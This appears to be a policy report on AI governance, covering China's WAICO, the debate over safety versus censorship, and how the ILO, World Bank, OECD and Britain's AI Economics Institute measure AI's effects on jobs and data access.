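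The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the United States is unlikely to accept a UN body that could stop American companies from releasing models, since it voted against even a scientific panel with no power over anyone. Second, the proposal is much harder on other governments than on China's. It criticises export controls and "small cliques", and it recommends China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as a reference for other countries, but it does not discuss how such rules might help a government trace its critics. Its safety proposals, such as joint testing and early warnings, would still be useful.

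### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The members then included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Ethiopia, but not India, Singapore or any EU country. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network.

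A council of WAICO's members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's first priority is to build members' ability to use AI, including through training and joint research. The other two are to match countries that need technology with suppliers and to support the UN's work on AI. Preventing harm is one of its stated aims, but none of the three priorities is devoted to it.

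WAICO is not yet operating. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun (2026) said in his *Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* that it had 38 founding members. He said China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement and would work to get the organisation running. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, and it has announced no research grants comparable to the Alignment Project's.

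It is debatable whether WAICO fits the UN-centred system that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants. It follows the principles of the UN Charter, and the Secretary-General attended the signing, but it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Supporters can argue that it will help poorer countries take part in UN talks. But a member that gets its models, training and technical standards from Shanghai may also find it easiest to adopt Chinese ways of testing AI. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to Chinese standards.

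### Research on AI and jobs

Chinese officials treat AI's effect on employment mainly as something to manage while the country adopts the technology quickly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through the economy. The council told officials to assess the risks to employment and to direct innovation towards uses that create jobs.

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security is responsible for employment policy and the NDRC coordinates AI Plus, but no public document seems to put either of them clearly in charge of research on AI and jobs. This split in responsibility matters because an employment ministry wants to know which workers will need help, while a planning agency that has promised rapid adoption may prefer studies of the new jobs AI creates.

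China's AI safety bodies have mostly not addressed AI's effects on work. TC260 includes employment among its risks, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group briefly mentions changes in the structure of employment. But none of the mechanisms in the group's long appendix deals with work, and no labour ministry or trade union is among the contributors. The group takes its figure on jobs from the American bank Goldman Sachs, which estimated that AI could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide.

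### Frontier safety or political control?

Outside observers interpret this activity in two ways. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes *Import AI*, concluded from the Shanghai tests that China cares about the same safety risks as the West. On this view, Chinese scientists are responding to the same models and evidence as their foreign colleagues, and the government is increasingly listening to them. The growth in papers, the founding of CnAISDA and the safety framework's coverage of loss of control support this view.

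Lingua Sinica disputed Clark's conclusion, pointing out that a substantial part of the CAC's tests for Chinese models checks whether they agree with the party's definition of safety. The national standard for chatbots and similar services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. Its list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other evidence suggests that economic growth also comes ahead of frontier safety. A second study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, even as officials spoke more concretely about catastrophic risks.

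Counting papers cannot show whether research is meant for safety or political censorship, because the same techniques serve both. A method that removes information about producing a nerve agent from a model could also remove information about the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Training a model to refuse requests for help creating a virus is much the same as training it to refuse requests for jokes about Xi Jinping.

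Companies must meet the CAC's content rules before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, while testing for loss of control or help with weapons is largely voluntary. China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that later guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, and that one state think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. The second reading therefore describes the binding rules better, although some of those rules have little to do with politics. For example, a recent regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for children.

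The first reading describes the research better, and the rules may be moving towards it. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The same brief covered the staged release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Staged release can be a safety measure, but it can also be a way to manage demand. Better evidence that the rules are changing would be a requirement that developers test for frontier risks, or a case in which a bad result on such a test kept a profitable model off the market.

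## Who decides how AI's effect on jobs is measured?

A few international organisations strongly influence how researchers measure AI's effect on jobs, mainly the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Bank, the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They do this by publishing measures and data that other people reuse. A labour ministry that wants to know how many workers AI might affect can apply the ILO's scores for each occupation to its own employment figures. This is much cheaper than studying every occupation itself, but the ministry's estimate will also omit whatever the ILO left out.

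The usual measure is exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or change. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the ILO, the OECD, the IMF and the World Economic Forum all rely on it. Most exposure studies start from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what people do in each occupation. The most influential scores date from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether AI could halve the time each O\*NET task takes. Economists were still using those scores in 2026, partly because the study was not designed to be repeated. Even Anthropic's figures on how people use its Claude models depend on them, because Anthropic does not count use for tasks that the 2023 scores rate as unexposed.

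### How the ILO calculates exposure

The ILO built its index in 2025 with NASK, Poland's national research institute, using nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains the method and applies it to 135 countries. Gmyrek works for the ILO, and Viollaz and Winkler work for the World Bank.

The calculation begins by scoring each task on how feasible it would be to automate with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, checks by experts and estimates from AI models. They describe technical feasibility, so a task can score highly even if no employer would find it worth automating.

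The researchers then calculate the mean and standard deviation of the task scores for each occupation. The standard deviation shows how much the tasks differ. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a data-entry clerk's four tasks score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so nearly the whole job is open to automation. A shop assistant's four tasks score 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.26, because software could answer customers' questions about the stock but could not put it on the shelves.

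The ILO uses these two numbers to sort occupations into six groups. Two groups contain jobs with little or no exposure. The other four, called gradients, run from jobs like the shop assistant's, with low average scores and very mixed tasks, to jobs like the clerk's. In gradients 1 and 2, the ILO expects AI mostly to help people do their work, which it calls augmentation. In gradients 3 and 4, automation is a bigger risk.

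The last step uses national employment figures. If 5 per cent of a country's workers are clerks, 10 per cent are shop assistants and nobody else has an exposed job, the country's exposure is 15 per cent. Every worker in an exposed occupation counts in full, so the figure does not mean that AI could do 15 per cent of the country's work.

### Adding digital access

People without a computer or an internet connection can get little direct help from AI, so some researchers adjust their estimates of exposure to AI for digital access. The table shows the effect of this adjustment with invented numbers for two countries.

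| Invented example | Workers in exposed jobs | Share of these who use a computer | Workers who are exposed and use a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Country B | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Country B: jobs AI might assist | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Country B: jobs AI might automate | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

Country A looks about twice as exposed as Country B before the adjustment and almost five times as exposed after it. The adjustment can also change how countries rank. If a third country had 20 per cent of its workers in exposed jobs, and only 20 per cent of those workers used a computer, it would fall from well above Country B to below it, at 4 per cent.

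The last two rows break down Country B's total. The adjustment removes from the count seven tenths of the jobs that AI might assist, but only one tenth of those it might automate. A government that saw only the total fall from 12 to 4.8 per cent might think a lack of computers was protecting its workers, when it was mostly keeping them from AI's benefits.

### Why disruption may reach poorer countries first

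Gmyrek and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Their data cover 135 countries with 67 per cent of the world's employment, but not China. For countries without a detailed survey of individual workers, they used broader employment tables and took the missing detail from a similar country. About 32 per cent of workers in high-income countries have jobs exposed to AI, compared with about 15 per cent in low-income countries. Most of the gap comes from jobs at risk of automation, because poorer countries have fewer office workers. The share of jobs that AI might assist varies much less.

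Data on internet access covered 49 countries with 43 per cent of world employment. Surveys recorded access in most of these countries, and a statistical model predicted it in the rest from factors such as age, education and occupation. In Mali, 12 per cent of workers have exposed jobs, but only a tenth of those workers are online, or 1.2 per cent of all workers. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online. Shop assistants make up a similar share of workers in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with only 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Across the sample, AI might assist 441.8 million jobs, but the people in 66.9 million of them lack internet access.

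The jobs most exposed to automation are mainly clerical, and clerical workers are usually online already, even in poor countries. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 per cent of that group have internet access. An employer could replace these workers without waiting for new infrastructure, while a driver or shopkeeper who might benefit from AI first needs a connection. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore think disruption may reach poorer countries before productivity gains do. They also fear a "white-collar bypass", in which the office jobs that brought many women in rich countries into paid work never appear in large numbers elsewhere.

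The argument is plausible, but the evidence on timing is indirect. Employers have a financial reason to replace a clerk with software only if the software is cheaper, and clerks earn little in the countries where a software licence is hardest to afford. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that AI has barely begun to spread in low-income countries. Fewer than 3 per cent of workers there have jobs at risk of automation. The data on internet access also mostly cover homes and private devices, so a clerk who goes online only at the office may count as unconnected.

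Outsourcing could bring disruption sooner, because a company in London that adopts AI can stop buying services from abroad whether or not its suppliers use AI. Betai and Chen's study of a large online labour marketplace, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that outsourced service positions fell by 39 per cent on average after ChatGPT's launch and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. Clients can drop a freelancer much faster than an employer can close an office, so these figures are probably a poor guide to office work in general.

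The ILO announced that the paper was a background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. When the report came out in August, the Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), was more optimistic. The Bank put 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It said AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

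Similar comparisons therefore supported a warning in March and an encouraging message in August. The two differ mainly in how heavily obstacles such as poor internet connections count. The Bank does say that governments must act quickly to improve electricity, internet access and skills. It also wants better evidence on which of the many AI pilot projects in developing countries produce results, something exposure scores cannot measure.

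### How much depends on the scoring?

The arithmetic in the ILO and World Bank paper is sound. In *Disruption Without Dividend?*, a World Bank check of the code, Ayala (2026) reproduced every chart and table. It is harder to establish whether the same scores suit every country, because the index assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere.

Gmyrek and colleagues tested that assumption with OECD and World Bank surveys of adults' skills in 46 countries. People in poorer countries did less analytical work, such as reading reports and solving unfamiliar problems, than people with similar jobs in rich countries. When the researchers adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking of exposure to AI, while Japan and Singapore rose. The ILO's standard scores therefore probably exaggerate exposure in poorer countries.

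The size of the correction is uncertain. The World Bank surveys date from 2012 to 2016 and covered only urban areas. Many people did not answer the questions about tasks, so the researchers predicted each person's tasks from how much they used a computer at work. This makes it hard to tell a lack of analytical work from a lack of computers.

Better national statistics would help measure AI's effect on jobs. At a discussion in the Philippines, the economist Alexis Antoniades asked for data on the tasks people do as well as their employment status, according to SunStar's *PH needs to map workers powering AI, says expert*.

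Even with perfect data on tasks, someone has to decide what counts as exposure. Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had seven AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The models' ratings differed from the 2023 scores mostly on tasks that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built yet. The 2023 scores give these tasks half credit.

In a hypothetical job, half the time goes on tasks that a chatbot can already speed up and half on tasks that need new software. The job's exposure is 50 per cent if the tasks needing new software don't count, 75 per cent if they count half and 100 per cent if they count fully. The version of the MIT index that its creators adjusted to match real use of Claude gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if such tasks count half, but more if they don't count. Mouchel and colleagues say that no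 data can settle how much these tasks should count, and they want anyone who uses exposure figures in policy to report the results under the alternatives.

The ILO has also warned about how jobs are scored for exposure to AI. A 2026 ILO brief compares three methods, according to People Matters' *New ILO brief warns AI exposure indicators are signals, not predictions*. Experts can judge the tasks in each job, but they bring their own assumptions. Researchers can match the text of patents to job descriptions. They can also ask an AI model what it could do, but its answers may overstate its abilities and leave out physical work.

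### What exposure leaves out

A government cannot use exposure scores to find out whether anyone has lost a job. The ILO brief calls these scores "early signals of possible change". They also don't predict wages, which might rise if AI makes a worker more productive or fall if it lets less skilled people do the same work.

Comparisons with employment figures have given mixed results. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) follows nine broad occupational groups in several countries. Employment grew faster overall in the groups more exposed to AI, but it tended to grow more slowly relative to the other groups when a country's index of AI hiring was high. Office work responds differently to booms and recessions, so the slower growth may have little to do with AI.

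Other researchers look for actual changes in payrolls and vacancies. In a 2026 study, economists at the London School of Economics used British tax records, which suggested that the number of people in work fell by 133,000 between late 2024 and early 2026. Sharma reports in *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* that official statistics showed a rise of 377,000. Partly because of this difference, the economists estimated that productivity grew by 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.3 per cent over the previous decade.

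The LSE economists think this is probably an early sign of AI's effect on the economy. But tax records show that jobs disappeared, not why, and the government had also raised the tax that employers pay on wages. Sharma also describes work by Bank of England economists, who found that vacancies had fallen fastest in the occupations where AI could most easily replace people. Online advertisements for customer service jobs have fallen by an average of 23 per cent a year since 2023. Researchers doing this kind of study still have to decide which occupations are vulnerable, so disputes about exposure scores affect their work too.

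Young people may feel the effects first. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Total employment has changed much less. Most economic institutions, including the European Central Bank, see only minor effects so far, according to Newswav's *AI gains must benefit workers, says UN*. Both findings can be true if employers are mostly hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have.

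A workshop in Brussels in June 2026 ranked four indicators highest: junior vacancies, exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and workers' share of national income. Social Europe's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that some participants complained that people treat exposure as a measure of displacement risk. The article calls for an EU counterpart to Britain's AI Economics Institute. Britain had already set up an AI and Future of Work Unit in government, partly because the evidence could not yet answer many important policy questions, according to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026).

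### What the ILO's director-general wants to know

Job quality is harder to track than employment because a worker can keep the same job and pay while the work gets worse. ILO director-general Gilbert Houngbo discusses both job quality and employment at length in *A moment of choice* (2026), the ILO's report for that year's International Labour Conference. For example, AI may help someone finish a task sooner, but the employer may then set tighter deadlines. Software can also record keystrokes, set pay and reject job applicants without anyone explaining how.

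Houngbo ends with questions for governments, employers and workers, and asks for their guidance on the ILO's research as well as its legal and policy work. The main subjects are:

- rights: whether existing labour standards are enough for workplace surveillance and for algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or assesses workers;
- employment: which policies turn productivity gains into more and better jobs, and how they can help women, young people and small firms;
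- social protection: how to support people whose careers are interrupted, and how to pay for that support as work changes;
- social dialogue, the ILO's term for talks between employers, unions and governments: how each side can get enough information about AI systems to negotiate over them;
- inequality between countries, and what happens when companies combine AI with robots.

The exposure index can help with only some of these questions. It may help identify which workers will need retraining, but lawyers would have to look for gaps in labour standards, and economists would need tax and benefit records to estimate the cost of supporting people between jobs. The index also leaves out the effects of putting AI into robots.

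The ILO is already trying to measure more than first-round exposure. It is working with the World Bank to add exposure scores to a model of the whole economy, beginning with Poland, which could show how wages and prices adjust after companies adopt AI. An ILO panel in February also planned to discuss better measurement and wider economic effects as research priorities, according to *AI and labour markets in early 2026* (2026). In *A moment of choice*, Houngbo wants skills forecasts to track changes in tasks as well as occupations, and asks what AI will mean for countries that have not fully industrialised.

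### Who controls the ILO's programme?

The ILO is the only UN agency where employers and unions vote alongside governments. Each of the 187 member states can send four voting delegates to the annual Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The Governing Body, which directs the organisation between Conferences, has the same balance, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. It sets the Conference's agenda and prepares the programme and budget for the Conference to approve.

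Staff have more freedom over individual studies. Delegates do not vote, for example, on the score for a shop assistant's tasks. The head of the research department authorised *Disruption without Dividend?* as a working paper, with a notice that its views were not necessarily the ILO's. A few months later, Houngbo used its main finding in the report to the Conference. Researchers can therefore bring an idea to the attention of the delegates, who decide whether the organisation acts on it.

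The ILO's work on digital platforms, such as ride-hailing apps, followed that route. In 2023 an ILO review concluded that existing labour standards did not fully address the problems of platform work and algorithmic management. The Governing Body then agreed to put new standards on the Conference's agenda. In 2027 the Conference will discuss a topic that includes something each group wants: how technology can bring about structural change in the economy, higher productivity and decent work.

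Houngbo does not attribute the report's questions to particular groups, but their likely supporters are fairly easy to guess. Unions can use research on surveillance and automated decisions when they bargain with employers. Social Europe reports that workers' organisations want the EU to extend its transparency rules for platforms to other sectors. Some ILO research already suits unions. In October 2026, two ILO researchers, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, found that discussions of AI ethics often leave out collective rights such as bargaining. They called for more work on combining AI ethics with labour standards, according to WAM's *ILO working paper explores how international labour standards can help guide* (2026).

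Employers have more to gain from studies of productivity, what AI costs small firms and who is liable when a supplier's software breaks labour law. Governments need to know which training schemes work and how much income support will cost. Sometimes the groups want the same research. For example, a union may suspect that a recruitment program discriminates, and an employer that bought it without understanding it may be just as keen to find out, because job applicants could sue.

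This arrangement gives workers a formal influence that they lack over the Singapore Consensus, which had no trade unionists among its contributors. But it works best for union members. Workers in informal employment, who have no contract or social insurance, are less likely to be represented by a union. Houngbo asks how social dialogue can include groups whose views often go unheard.

### The OECD, the IMF and the LSE forum

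The OECD influences research on jobs partly by deciding what to ask in its surveys. Its Survey of Adult Skills supplied much of the data on tasks for the ILO and World Bank paper. The survey had fine enough job categories in only seven countries, all OECD members, so the researchers could compare detailed occupations only in those countries.

The OECD also helps run a network of observatories on AI and work with the ILO and the French labour ministry. *Skills in the AI age*, an OECD paper, looks at how AI's effects on jobs differ between sectors, regions, cities and skill levels. *AI@Work Labs*, a report on the OECD's AI website, argues for studying how people adopt and negotiate over AI in actual workplaces. This could explain why two offices with the same exposure score treat their staff differently, though a few case studies cannot give a national total.

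The IMF's best-known contribution is a 2024 study of generative AI and the future of work. It sorted exposed jobs by how likely AI was to complement the worker, using features such as responsibility for other people. A surgeon and a call-centre worker might both have high exposure, but the IMF would expect the surgeon to keep control of the work. The ILO instead looks at how much exposure scores vary across a job's tasks.

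The LSE tried to bring this research together at its first Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences. The forum met on 16 and 17 September 2026 to discuss AI and labour markets, with keynote speeches from the OECD, the ILO and UNESCO, according to the LSE's *Global Forum 2026*. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, supported the forum, which aimed to build momentum towards what the LSE called a "shared international agenda".

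One session on the number of jobs covered which kinds of work AI can automate, what new work it creates and what happens to total employment. Speakers were to identify the biggest gaps in the evidence and the new methods needed to fill them. A separate session on job quality covered which aspects of work matter, how AI affects them and what researchers should study next. Exposure research cannot give job quality its own place on the agenda, as this session did.

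The forum also made national differences a research priority, with talks on South Africa, China, India and South Korea. Another session examined the evidence for policies such as retraining, welfare reform and taxation. Trade unions had their own session, with speakers from Britain, South Korea and Latin America, but no main session was specifically about employers' organisations. The programme listed questions for discussion but did not rank or fund them.

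The LSE published its "State of AI and Society" reports to coincide with the forum. The reports synthesise evidence and cover what researchers do not know, so they can point others towards new projects. The university is also preparing a permanent Global Institute for Future Technologies and Society, which will study labour markets among other subjects, according to The Korea Times' *LSE says global challenges in AI era demand stronger social sciences* (2026). The LSE already has agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft that give students and staff access to AI tools. To study how those companies' products affect jobs, the new institute would also need data that only the companies hold.

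## Who holds the data needed to study AI and jobs?

AI companies have records of how people use their models, and governments have records of who has a job and what it pays. Researchers need both to find out whether AI is changing employment, but they have rarely been able to join them. If an insurer in Leeds starts processing claims with Claude and then hires fewer trainees, Anthropic can see the insurer's usage rise and HMRC, the British tax authority, can see from payroll returns that it has fewer young staff, but neither has both records.

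Without joined records, people often ask companies what they expect to happen instead. In October 2026 the accountancy firm Deloitte found that 52 per cent of finance chiefs at large British businesses expected AI to reduce their headcount. It had surveyed 66 of them, according to Bloomberg's *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms*, so 52 per cent is about 34 people.

Britain seems to have gone furthest in trying to improve the data available for this research. Its AI Economics Institute, which opened in June 2026, wants to link data from AI companies and their customers with the government's tax records.

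### What the AI companies publish

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. Software matches samples of conversations with Claude to the most similar work tasks on the American O\*NET list, and Anthropic releases the totals. The first edition covered only people with free or individual paid accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic added figures by country and a sample of traffic through its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Users handed Claude a whole task in about three quarters of the API sample and about half of the ordinary chats.

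In the same month, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT, written with the Harvard economist David Deming. About 70 per cent of the messages were unrelated to work, but the study covered only consumer accounts, not the versions OpenAI sells to businesses. The researchers also matched about 130,000 users to public information about their occupations, inside a secure system that released results only for groups. This was a small version of the data linkage Britain wants, but it lacked the payroll records that would show what happened to people's jobs.

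The figures AI companies publish are generally totals that exclude enterprise accounts, according to HeadTopics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. This is a serious gap, because an employer that replaces staff with AI will probably do it through an enterprise account. Anthropic's API figures are a partial exception, but nobody outside the company can use them to see which firms are automating what.

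Each company also sees only its own customers. If a bank moves its work from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's usage figures will fall and Anthropic's will rise, even though the bank uses as much AI as before. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) gives this partial view as a reason for working with several companies.

Published usage data influence research well beyond the United States. An economist in Warsaw or Seoul can download Anthropic's usage totals for free, while getting access to a national payroll database may take months of applications. This makes it much easier to study what people ask Claude to do than what happens to their wages afterwards. Anthropic also began offering researchers grants of up to $50,000 in June 2025 to study AI's economic effects, and it planned events in Europe as well as Washington.

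The companies hire prominent economists too. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026 and then helped organise a statement urging governments to prepare for AI's economic impact. Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists OpenAI's finance chief and an Anthropic co-founder among the signatories, along with Simon Johnson, who chairs the British institute. The overlap shows how small the circle of people working on this subject is, though signing the same statement does not compromise anyone.

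### How Britain got an institute

The idea of a government unit for this research came partly from the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of technology, work and wellbeing led by the Nobel-winning economist Christopher Pissarides. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, gave the review £1.8 million, and the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) hosted it. The review's final report in January 2025 recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government, according to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026).

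A year later, the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in its technology department. The review's former programme director, Abby Gilbert, joined the unit's expert panel. Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, also joined the panel, according to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work* (2026).

The unit had existed for less than two months when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, used a speech on 17 March to promise an AI Economics Institute modelled on the AI Security Institute (Reeves, 2026, *Mais Lecture 2026*). The institute opened on 8 June as a joint body of the Treasury and the technology department, and absorbed the unit along with its work programme, its talks with unions and its access to LinkedIn data.

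Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize and was once the IMF's chief economist. He had warned in April that AI was putting good jobs at risk, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist* (2026). The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), reflects his interests. It includes a question about the conditions for "pro-worker AI", a phrase Johnson had used in earlier work with Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

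The prospectus lists eight priority research questions about AI's current effects on the economy. Two are directly about workers: how their tasks, pay and jobs are changing, and how the effects differ between groups and regions. Another is about how income is divided between workers and owners. The other five cover adoption, productivity, competition and trade. The institute also plans to model possible futures, including what AI might do to tax revenue and public spending.

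In the October Budget a new chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute an extra £23 million over three years, or just under £8 million a year. HM Treasury also cites £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry, which presumably includes money the institute already had. The £10 million is equal to a sixth of the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget. It should pay for a good team of economists, but they will depend on other people's data. The money will also support international research during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which could help the institute spread its methods abroad.

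Other departments already rely on the institute. In November the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked the Department for Work and Pensions how it was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western, answering for the department, pointed to the institute's new funding, a government taskforce and training schemes. The exchange contains no figures on either kind of job (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Labour Market*).

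### How to link company data with tax records

HeadTopics reports that Johnson sees a combined dataset as the holy grail of economic analysis. The plan is at an early stage, and in the prospectus the government commits only to exploring ways of getting data on how people use AI models and of linking public and private sources.

Statisticians have a standard way of linking a company's records to government data. An AI company would supply a list of its British business customers, with the date each one started using its models and how much it used them each month. A separate team would use each customer's name, address and company number to find it in the government's register of businesses, then replace those details with a code. The analysts would receive only the coded file. They would add payroll records showing how many people each firm employed, their ages and pay, and who joined or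 left. Before releasing a table, staff would check that nobody could identify a person or firm from it.

The matching would be far from perfect. Many businesses buy AI through a cloud provider or as part of another product, so the model's developer may not know who the final user is. One account may serve twenty subsidiaries. Employees who use their own ChatGPT accounts at work would not appear as business users.

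British payroll returns also don't record occupation. A linked file could show that a software firm had a third fewer employees under 25, but not whether it had fewer programmers or fewer receptionists. According to HeadTopics, Johnson hopes to track which jobs are disappearing and appearing in real time, but tax records alone cannot show that. LinkedIn profiles could supply job titles, but LinkedIn's members are more often office workers than cleaners or carers, and they don't always update their profiles when they lose a job. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so the institute would depend on one AI company for two kinds of data.

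The institute will also get information from employers. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists 33 organisations that agreed to share data and insights about their use of AI, including HSBC, Rolls-Royce and BT. The group is useful for studying how large firms reorganise work, but it is a poor sample of the British economy. It has no supermarket, hospital or care-home operator, and several members, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Oracle, sell AI themselves. Small firms are mostly absent, and they are less likely to use AI. In UK government figures published in January, 36 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 14 per cent of those with five to nine.

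### Could linked records prove that AI was the cause?

With a linked file, researchers could compare firms that adopt an AI tool with similar firms that don't. In an example with invented numbers, the adopters go from 10,000 employees to 9,500 over a year, while the other firms go from 10,000 to 9,700. The comparison suggests that the tool accounts for 200 of the adopters' 500 lost jobs, because the other firms lost 300 without it. Someone who looked only at the adopters might blame AI for all 500. Researchers could also use payroll records to see how many of the people who left found work elsewhere, and at what pay.

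The figure of 200 is right only if employment in both groups would have changed in the same way without AI. A firm with falling sales may buy AI and cut staff for the same reason, in which case the figure is too high. If the adopters take customers from the other firms, it is too low, because AI also caused some of the 300 job losses at those firms. Researchers can check whether employment in the two groups was already changing differently before the tool arrived. A better test would be for a large employer to give the tool to randomly chosen offices first, but that requires the employer's cooperation.

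British evidence from before the institute opened shows why this matters. In its January assessment, the UK government cited a McKinsey analysis which found that job adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21 per cent in the least exposed. But interest rates began to rise in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and high rates especially hurt finance, information and professional services, which also have the most exposed jobs. Hospitality, which has little exposure, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

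A Danish study comes closest to what Britain has in mind. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They found no measurable effect on either, even among people who used the tools every day. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations, because the researchers knew who was using AI. But their data came from a period when most people used AI only as a chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of the agents of 2026.

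Even a perfect British dataset would miss the jobs lost abroad when British companies outsource less. Freelancers are also hard to track because they report their income once a year, well after they earn it.

### What other countries can use

Other countries besides Britain have good payroll records. Statistics Canada already links the tax files of employers and their workers, and it surveys businesses about whether they use AI. South Korea's central bank used pension records to study young workers. It reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost about 211,000 jobs in three years, nearly all of them in industries highly exposed to AI. This finding is limited, as British officials warn about such data, because the records show which industry people worked in but not whether their employers had adopted AI.

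In the EU, employment records belong to 27 countries with different rules on access, so a European version of the institute would have to negotiate with national authorities as well as AI companies. It would have one legal advantage, because since the end of 2024 EU law has allowed statistics offices to demand data from private companies when they need it for official statistics.

India's problem is the opposite of Britain's. It is one of the largest markets for both ChatGPT and Claude, so American companies hold a lot of data on how Indians use AI. But most Indian workers have informal jobs that leave no payroll record, so researchers have to rely on household surveys. Linking usage data to payrolls would mainly provide information about the minority with formal jobs.

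### Should companies have to share their data?

Johnson and the British government favour voluntary cooperation. According to HeadTopics, Johnson says that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have not turned down any of the institute's data requests, and that businesses have been candid about how AI is changing roles and wages. He contrasts Britain's readiness to talk with what he regards as a restrictive approach in the EU. Voluntary agreements are also quick. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the government at the launch, less than three months after Reeves's speech. A law would have taken much longer to pass, and its questions might have been out of date by the time companies had to answer them.

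The absence of refusals is less reassuring because the institute has not said what it asked for. Officials who depend on companies' goodwill may avoid requests they expect a company to reject. In the joint statement, the four companies commit to sharing "insights about AI use and adoption", building on what they already publish. They do not promise to share records of individual business accounts, and the statement does not prevent them from leaving if a study damages their sales.

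The four companies also have a say in what the institute studies. The statement provides for a working group of the government and the companies to "accelerate the Institute's research agenda". An advisory board will include members from labour market institutions, business and universities. Unions have their own talks with the institute, but these have a narrower purpose than the working group, which is to help workers adapt and find new jobs. A union might prefer to ask whether an employer should have introduced the system at all.

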